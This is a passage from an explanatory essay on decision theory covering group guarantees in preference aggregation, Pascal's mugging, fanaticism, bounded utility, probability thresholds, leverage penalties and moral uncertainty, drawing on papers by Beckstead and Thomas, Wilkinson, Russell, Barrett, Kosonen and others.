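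The product of gains has another weakness, which *Geometric UDT* acknowledges. If two parties want exactly opposite things, no plan can give both a gain. A plan that helps everyone else and leaves those two where they were has a product of zero, the same as no agreement, so the rule doesn't favor it. Someone who benefits from deadlock could cause one by inventing a claimant who opposes an existing one on every point. The essay suggests requiring the support of a winning coalition instead of everyone, but then some parties lose their guarantee.

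Some claimants may want to do harm. Lee and colleagues compare linear averaging to picking one member at random, in proportion to weight, and letting that member decide. If a group actually decides this way, and a member with a guaranteed 5% weight wants to wreck the project, that member has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of being picked at least once in 20 decisions. If a single bad decision can't be undone, a minimum chance of control is as dangerous as a minimum probability on a fatal action. A minimum benefit is safer, because it entitles the member to be looked after without letting them decide for the group.

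### Floors for groups

One way to remove the reward for splitting is to guarantee each group a share and divide it among the members. If fishermen have 5% between them, a fisherman who registers ten times takes weight only from other fishermen. But people then have a reason to fight over which groups are listed. If the list later separates river fishermen from sea fishermen and guarantees each 5%, fishermen double their share. A person who belongs to three groups also benefits from three guarantees.

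The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that developers state whether they define success by the judgments of the whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so a guarantee to "every group" means little until someone publishes a list of the groups it covers.

A group's guarantee may also not benefit its members. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) gives a method whose guarantees hold for every listed group at once, even if the groups overlap. The guarantee for a group is stronger when its members agree more. The paper measures disagreement as the gap between what members would get on average if each had their own favourite answer and what they get on average from the best single policy for the group. If these averages are 1 and 0.95, the gap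 is 0.05, and a policy that is nearly best for the group serves its members well on average. If half the group wants the opposite of what the other half wants, the gap is large and the general guarantee is much weaker.

Members of smaller groups usually agree more, which is a reason to define groups narrowly. But narrower definitions produce more groups, so each group's guaranteed share must be smaller, and each group supplies less data about what its members want. Narrow groups are also easier to invent. Only a limited number of groups can have a guaranteed share, so the people who draw up the list decide which groups get one.

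## Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

A person can exploit a small guaranteed weight by promising something enormous, if the target never assigns a promise zero probability. This can work just as well as posing as ten claimants.

### Pascal's mugging

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens that, if refused, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to kill so many people that no one could write out the number in ordinary digits. The threat is almost certainly a lie. But even if the victim gives it only a one in a trillion chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is still too large to write out, so the calculation favours paying.

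In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the problem into a dialogue, which *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells and extends. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to return the next day with double the money. Pascal refuses because he sees only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, which gives the offer an expected value of 2,000 × 10/1,000, or 20 livres. However low a probability Pascal assigns, the mugger can make up for it by raising the reward, and he ends up claiming magical powers from the Seventh Dimension.

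The name "Pascal's mugging" alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so excluding infinite rewards from the calculation doesn't block his argument.

### Why a floor is easier to exploit than a prior

The mugger succeeds whenever the probability an agent assigns to the promise falls more slowly than the promise grows. A standing floor on probabilities guarantees this. If an agent gives every claim at least one chance in a million, a promise worth a billion has an expected value of at least 1,000, and no evidence of the mugger's dishonesty can reduce it below that. A prior that only has to stay above zero can fall faster than the promise grows. The table shows what a promise is worth to three agents.

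| Promised value | Floor of one in a million | Probability of 1/value | Probability of 1/value² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 | 0.000000001 |
| 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 | 0.000000000001 |

The mugger gains nothing by exaggerating to the second agent, and he makes his offer worse by exaggerating to the third.

An agent also can't coherently assign the same minimum probability to every claim a mugger could make. He might deliver exactly one day of bliss, exactly two days, and so on without end, but at most a million mutually exclusive claims can each have a one-in-a-million probability. The agent would have to apply the minimum only to a list of claims, and the mugger would then choose his promise from that list.

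Hiller and Hasan's mugger gets around a falling prior by asking Pascal for the probability that he will deliver on any promise he might make. This is a single claim, so Cromwell's rule seems to require a positive answer, and once Pascal gives one, the mugger can choose a reward large enough to make up for the low probability. Pascal can reply that the size of the promise is evidence. If liars are much more likely than real magicians to name enormous numbers, hearing one should lower the odds that the mugger is honest. But this protects Pascal only if the odds keep falling as fast as the promises grow.

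Pascal then offers a formula. The chance that the mugger can deliver x days of bliss is

1 / (1,000,000 × (x + 1,000))

so no promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger introduces his boss, who says that whenever he promises x days, 2^x colleagues silently promise the same. The number of possible benefactors now grows faster than the probability shrinks, and the expected reward has no limit. Pascal could switch to a formula that falls faster still, but the mugger could describe a more powerful boss. Pascal admits that he has no reason for changing his formula except to keep his wallet.

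### Fanaticism and the devil's trades

Fanaticism is the thesis that a large enough prize can make up for any probability, however tiny. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it more exactly. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V large enough that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if value has no upper limit, because a probability ε of gaining V is better than a certain gain of v whenever V is greater than v/ε, however small ε is. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving more than a trillion lives has a higher expected value than saving 1,000 for certain.

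*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to avoid letting tiny probabilities of enormous stakes decide what to do, though many people find this absurd. Suppose a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on.

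| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than one in 10^21 |

Each trade looks worthwhile because it multiplies the prize by ten and hardly changes the risk, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night.

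Any theory of how to rank gambles must therefore be timid, reckless or non-transitive, and all three are unattractive. A timid theory doesn't rank every ticket above the one before it, so at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a tiny loss of probability. A reckless theory (Beckstead and Thomas's term for a fanatical one) ranks the last ticket above the first. A non-transitive theory ranks each ticket above the one before it but doesn't rank the last above the first.

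Recklessness has costs besides making people pay muggers. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and saves two lives if that happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third and so on. This is the St Petersburg gamble, and its expected value is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which has no limit. The gamble therefore ranks above every result it could produce. A player who has just saved a million lives would give them up for another game.

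Reckless agents also become obsessed with infinite value. If a tiny chance of a large finite prize beats a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize does too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on looking for a way to create infinite value, even as it grows more and more certain that there isn't one.

### Putting a limit on utility

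The traditional defence against recklessness is to give utility an upper limit. Suppose the utility of x extra days of happy life is

x / (x + 10,000)

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Ten days for certain have a utility of about 0.001. A one-in-a-million chance of any number of days has a utility below 0.000001, so the mugger has nothing to offer.

Unfortunately, this limit applies to likely gains as well as unlikely ones. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers an agent that is almost certain the world contains 10^10 people but sees one chance in 10^18 that it contains only the agent. One option adds 10^60 happy lives if the world is large, and the other adds one life if the world is small. Suppose utility is 1 − e^(−N/100,000,000), where N is the number of lives. A world of 10^10 people is then within about 4 × 10^(−44) of the limit, so the first option can't add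 more than that. The second adds about 10^(−26) on average, so the agent prefers it, even though it has only one chance in 10^18 of adding a life and the first option is almost certain to add 10^60.

Bounded utility also makes the value of helping people today depend on events nobody can influence. If enough people lived wonderful lives in distant galaxies long ago, utility is already close to its limit, and ending world poverty would add almost nothing. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of people's welfare, bounded theories recommend some gambles that are better for nobody and worse for some.

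An upper limit on utility isn't enough to stop Yudkowsky's mugger, because he makes a threat. The agent also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. As a disaster approaches that limit, each new victim counts for less, which is much harder to accept than diminishing returns from extra years of bliss.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another defence is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714. In 2014 Nicholas Smith argued that rational agents may ignore small enough probabilities, and in 2019 Bradley Monton argued that they should.

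One reason to favour thresholds is that the usual argument for maximising expected value doesn't cover long shots. That argument says the policy does well over many repetitions because gains and losses average out, but as Kosonen points out, whether they do depends on which gambles come up. Somebody who accepts a million separate bets, each with one chance in a trillion of winning, still has a 99.9999% chance of never winning.

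The simplest threshold fails because the probability of an outcome depends on how finely the agent divides the possibilities. Suppose the agent ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million, and someone offers it a 50% chance of ten more happy years. If it lists a million slightly different, equally likely ways those years could go, each has a probability of one in two million, so the agent ignores them all and treats the offer as worthless.

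Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, though they don't endorse it. The agent sorts outcomes from worst to best and sets aside the two ends, such as the best and worst 0.1%, which it uses only to break ties. Dividing an outcome into finer versions no longer matters, because the finer versions stay next to each other in the order. With this threshold, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about as much as saving ten lives, because prizes above 1,024 lives have a combined probability below 0.1% and are set aside.

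Tail discounting still produces strange results near the threshold. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life. The agent remains fanatical above the threshold, so it still prefers a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize to any guaranteed outcome.

Barrett points out that tail discounting also fails when the good outcome might happen anyway. Suppose a research project has one chance in 10^18 of producing a future with 10^27 happy lives. The agent ignores the project if nothing else could produce such a future. But if such a future already has an independent 1% chance, it is no longer in the tail, and the agent counts the extra 10^(−18) in full. A mugger could exploit this by offering to raise the probability of something already fairly likely.

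Barrett's preferred remedy is to apply the threshold to the difference an action makes. The agent subtracts what would have happened anyway and then ignores tiny chances of a huge change. This can go wrong when the outcome depends on many people. Suppose ten million people could each lower the risk of a disaster by one in ten million with almost no sacrifice, and all of them ignore probabilities below one in a million. Then nobody acts, and the whole risk remains. Kosonen discusses such conflicts as each-we dilemmas.

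An agent with a threshold can also lose money by making foreseeable choices. Suppose it ignores probabilities below 1%. If a coin lands heads, the agent will choose between £1,000 for certain and a 1.5% chance of £1 million. It knows it would take the gamble, which has an expected value of £15,000. Before the toss, however, that plan has only a 0.75% chance of paying out, so the agent considers it worthless. It will therefore pay £100 for a contract that commits it to the £1,000, even though it could choose the same £1,000 after the toss without paying. The agent could avoid the loss by sticking to a plan made in advance, but it would then sometimes have to act against its preferences at the time. Kosonen considers money pumps of this kind a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities.

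### Priors that penalise large stakes

The economist Robin Hanson responded to Yudkowsky by proposing a change to the prior. If one person's decision settles the fate of N people, then only about one person in N can be in such a position. Hanson therefore divides the probability of such a claim by N, an adjustment that Yudkowsky later called the leverage penalty. If the mugger's story would otherwise deserve one chance in a billion, his threat to kill N people counts as

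N × 1/N × one in a billion

or a billionth of a death, however large N is.

Evidence can overcome this penalty when the stakes are large but ordinary. A claim that a decision affects all 8 billion people on Earth loses about 33 bits, and if the claim is about an asteroid, a good telescope can supply that much evidence. A claim about 10^100 people loses 332 bits. Yudkowsky objected in 2013 that for numbers like the one in his story, the penalty is so large that no human experience could overcome it, even seeing the stranger tear open the sky to show his powers. The agent could therefore never learn that it was wrong to disbelieve the stranger, even though its prior for the claim is positive.

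A milder prior may not be enough. In 2009 Peter de Blanc proved that if an agent gives weight to every computable hypothesis and its utility has no limit, then, under some further assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Under the universal prior, for example, a few extra symbols in a program can turn 10^10 into 10^(10^10), which raises the stakes by far more than the added length lowers the program's weight. As the programs get longer, the products of probability and utility keep growing, so their sum doesn't converge. Such an agent couldn't use expected utility to decide whether to pay the mugger, or even whether to drink tea or coffee. Favouring simple hypotheses therefore doesn't protect an agent against muggers, because a simple hypothesis can have enormous stakes.

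### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan try to show that Pascal can refuse to pay without changing his utilities or ignoring small probabilities. Pascal notices the reward for paying because the mugger has mentioned it, but there may be just as many unmentioned rewards for refusing. Perhaps some other being gives bliss to people who keep their wallets, or the boss is secretly working against the mugger. If these possibilities are symmetrical, they cancel out and Pascal can ignore them all. A similar objection to Pascal's wager is that many possible gods might each reward something different.

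However, the possibilities have to balance almost perfectly. If the mugger promises 10^15 days and the chance of getting them is only one in a trillion higher if you pay than if you refuse, paying is still worth 1,000 days in expectation. Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if such possibilities cancelled exactly in every case. The mugger's promise is also evidence, however weak, that paying brings the reward. The reply works best when an agent has no information about which choice the hidden powers favour.

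### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's replies

Some philosophers accept fanaticism because every way of avoiding it has serious drawbacks. Wilkinson's central example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life and on research into computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might allow infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism has consequences that are harder to accept than choosing the research.

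One of those consequences is that an agent's preference can reverse when both options are scaled up equally. Suppose an agent would never give up saving 1,000 lives for certain for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more, but would give up saving one life for certain if the prize at those odds were large enough. If the certain life and the prize are both multiplied by 1,000, the agent refuses the trade. Wilkinson finds this reversal hard to justify if every life is worth the same. The agent could avoid it by refusing to give up even the smallest certain benefit at those odds. But then, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, an arbitrarily small difference in probability has to outweigh any difference in the size of the prize.

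Wilkinson's strongest argument uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it has at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some. Suppose an agent cares about the total value of the world but doesn't know how much value the past contained, and it can either save one life for certain or take a small chance of saving a vast number. Saving the one life brings the total up to a given level only if it would otherwise fall short by at most one life's worth of value, whereas the gamble, if it succeeds, can make up a huge shortfall. When the agent is uncertain enough about the past, tiny shortfalls are so unlikely compared with larger ones that the gamble stochastically dominates.

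Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, restates the conclusion Wilkinson draws from this. An agent that rejects fanaticism and is unsure how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley must choose the long shot because of that uncertainty. Yet it knows that if it learned the truth, whatever that was, it would prefer the certain life. Choosing the long shot while knowing this seems irrational.

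Russell shows that the general principles behind such arguments can't all be true. One of them, separability, is that the ranking of two options shouldn't depend on what happens in a distant galaxy that neither affects. Beckstead and Thomas use cases of this kind against timidity. Russell's counterexample starts from the St Petersburg gamble, W. A player who ends gamble X or Y with n lives would have ended W, at the same probability, with n + 1, so W is clearly better than either. An extra coin decides how the results line up:

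| Lives saved if the first heads is on toss 1, 2, 3 … | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2, 4, 8 … | 2, 4, 8 … |
| X | 1, 1, 1 … | 3, 7, 15 … |
| Y | 3, 7, 15 … | 1, 1, 1 … |
| X here and Y far away | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |
| W here and W far away | 4, 8, 16 … | 4, 8, 16 … |

Separability implies that replacing W with X here makes things worse, and that replacing W with Y far away makes them even worse. But the last two rows are identical, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and counts only the number of happy lives must give up separability.

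Russell also proves that separability, the principle behind the Indus Valley argument, implies that fanaticism is false when combined with stochastic dominance. The argument's premises therefore contradict each other. Restricted versions of these premises can still support fanaticism, such as one that applies separability only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept the restricted version and reject the general one, and leaves open whether fanaticism is true.

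Barrett draws the firmer conclusion that the remaining question is which moderate theory to adopt. In Barrett's view, fanaticism is very implausible to begin with, and some of the arguments for it work only against particular moderate theories, such as bounded utility, while the others raise problems that fanatics face too.

### A permissive view

Rationality may not settle whether to take a long shot. Russell mentions a permissive theory of risk, advocated by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, under which rationality requires no particular utility function. One person may then accept longer shots than another without either being irrational, although there are limits in both directions.

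Complete fanaticism is one extreme. Suppose a fanatic owns a St Petersburg gamble, and a dealer offers to swap its result, whatever it is, for a new gamble that yields one life less than the original. The fanatic ranks the new gamble above every possible result, so she always accepts and ends up with a plainly worse gamble than the one she started with.

The other extreme is complete caution, where an agent ignores any change that has only one chance in a million of mattering. Suppose such an agent holds a lottery with a million equally likely tickets, each worth at least a million happy days. Someone offers to add a day to every ticket and take a million days from ticket 1. The agent accepts, then accepts the same offer for each of the other tickets in turn. After a million trades, every ticket has gained and lost a million days, so the agent has the same lottery it started with, even though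 it judged every trade an improvement.

Between these limits, an agent may use any bounded utility function that gives better outcomes higher utility, however high or low the bounds. This may seem to permit almost anything. But stochastic dominance still applies, and uncertainty about the rest of the world gives it a great deal of force. If value adds up across everyone who ever lives, the unaffected part of the total might easily be uncertain by a billion lives' worth. For suitably spread-out uncertainty and a large enough prize, the long shot dominates roughly when

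probability of success > certain benefit / spread of the background uncertainty

| Certain benefit given up | Probability the long shot needs if the spread is a billion lives |
|---|---|
| 1 life | One in a billion |
| 1,000 lives | One in a million |
| 1 million lives | One in a thousand |

Even an agent with bounded utility must then accept many gambles that look fanatical, such as giving up one life for certain in exchange for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a global catastrophe. When the probability is lower than in these gambles, stochastic dominance no longer determines the choice, and the agent may refuse however large the prize. If meeting the mugger's demand means losing as much good as a thousandth of a life, the agent can refuse when the chance that he is honest is below about one in a trillion.

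The argument has less force for someone who doesn't add up value across distant times and places. It also doesn't apply to Barrett's rule about making a difference, because that rule leaves the background out of the calculation, but this means that someone who follows the rule will sometimes choose a stochastically dominated option.

### When the uncertainty is about morality

An agent that rejects fanaticism can still end up acting like a fanatic if it isn't certain that fanaticism is wrong. Suppose it is almost certain of a moral theory on which no outcome is worth more than 100. It gives one chance in a million to another theory, on which each happy life is worth 1 and there is no limit. A project has one chance in a billion of creating 10^20 happy lives. The second theory contributes

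10^(−6) × 10^(−9) × 10^20 = 100,000

to the project's expected value. Nothing the first theory recommends can compete with that.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Harsanyi's theorem applies to theories as well as to people. Suppose the agent and every theory it takes seriously rank options by expected utility, and the agent shares any preference that one theory has and no other opposes. Then the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with positive weights. If any of those utilities has no limit, neither does the sum, so the agent is reckless. Under Cromwell's rule, the agent should keep some credence in every theory that might be true, and a single theory with unlimited utility is enough to dominate its decisions.

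The simplest way to keep improbable theories with enormous stakes from dominating a decision is to follow whichever theory has the highest credence. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended this rule, called My Favourite Theory, in 2014. An agent that follows it ignores a theory with a credence of one in a million, but also ignores one with 49% if another has 51%. The result can also depend on how the agent counts theories, because splitting the favourite into two versions divides its credence and may put a rival in first place.

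A moral parliament, which Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed in 2009, gives theories with low credence some influence, but limits it. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. They bargain as though an option with 10% of the votes had a 10% chance of winning, which gives minorities something to trade. But the parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes. A theory with 1% of the credence has 1% of the delegates, whether it implies that a million lives are at stake or 10^100.

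Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt have studied a related method, which treats the theories as parties to a bargain and maximizes the Nash product, the product of their gains. Suppose a donor with £1 million gives 99% credence to a theory that values only malaria prevention and 1% to one that values only a long-shot research project. Each theory's value is proportional to the money its cause receives. If the credences serve as weights in the product, malaria prevention gets £990,000 and research gets £10,000. Multiplying the stakes of the research by a trillion doesn't change this split, because rescaling one theory's values doesn't affect which split maximizes the product. Maximizing expected value would instead give all the money to research after that change.

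These methods avoid Beckstead and Thomas's result by violating one of its assumptions. The Nash product, for example, doesn't rank gambles by expected utility, so it can lead to the same kind of inconsistent planning as thresholds do. Its recommendation also depends on what each theory would get if the bargaining failed, which delegates, like human claimants, have a reason to misstate. A cap on influence helps less when the decision is a single yes or no, because there is no budget to share and nothing to trade.

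The cap limits how much money is allocated to a fanatical theory, but not how that money is used. The research delegates would still spend their £10,000 on the longest shot they could find, and would trade away their votes on every other question to make it slightly more likely to succeed. A donor who wants to take the theory seriously might reasonably accept this.

### Asteroids and muggers

An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once every 150 million years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is about one in 1.5 million. If it would kill 8 billion people, the expected toll is about 5,300 deaths, which justifies spending a good deal on telescopes. Yet a rule that ignored probabilities below one in a million would exclude this risk. Any threshold low enough to include it would also include a mugger's story that had a one-in-a-million chance of being true,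 so probability alone can't separate the two cases.

Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* compares two offers, each with a very unlikely reward. In the first, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic. In the second, a warlord asks for the same amount and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Snow in Los Angeles fits our understanding of how the world works, while the magic would force us to abandon it. Kaczmarek calls an outcome outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that together have almost none of the agent's credence, and argues that a rational agent may ignore such outcomes.

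The agent has to consider all its models together. Suppose someone builds a device that would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. A person who finds the two theories equally credible shouldn't switch the device on, even though the disaster looks outlandish to a supporter of the rival theory.

By this test, an asteroid impact is an ordinary risk. Astronomers estimate its probability from craters and orbits. They can also use telescopes to check whether a large asteroid is on its way. The expected toll depends on how many people live on Earth, so nobody can raise it just by making a bigger claim. The mugger, by contrast, chooses his own stakes, and his word is the only evidence for them.

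Some real decisions fall between these cases. If the agent also counts 10^16 people who might live in the future, preventing the asteroid impact is worth nearly 7 billion lives on average, and a project with one chance in a trillion of preventing human extinction is worth 10,000 lives. Extinction is plausible, but the 10^16 figure rests on assumptions about the distant future that nobody can check. A campaigner can multiply it by 1,000 by assuming that people will settle other planets. The agent should at least consider whether a larger estimate of the stakes should also be given a lower probability.

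Ignoring outlandish possibilities is also risky if the agent's understanding of the world is wrong. In the eighteenth century, many educated Europeans dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folk tales. In 1803 about 3,000 stones fell near the French town of L'Aigle, and an investigation by the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot convinced most of the remaining doubters. His evidence could change their minds only because they had given the possibility a probability above zero, even though they had ignored it in practice.
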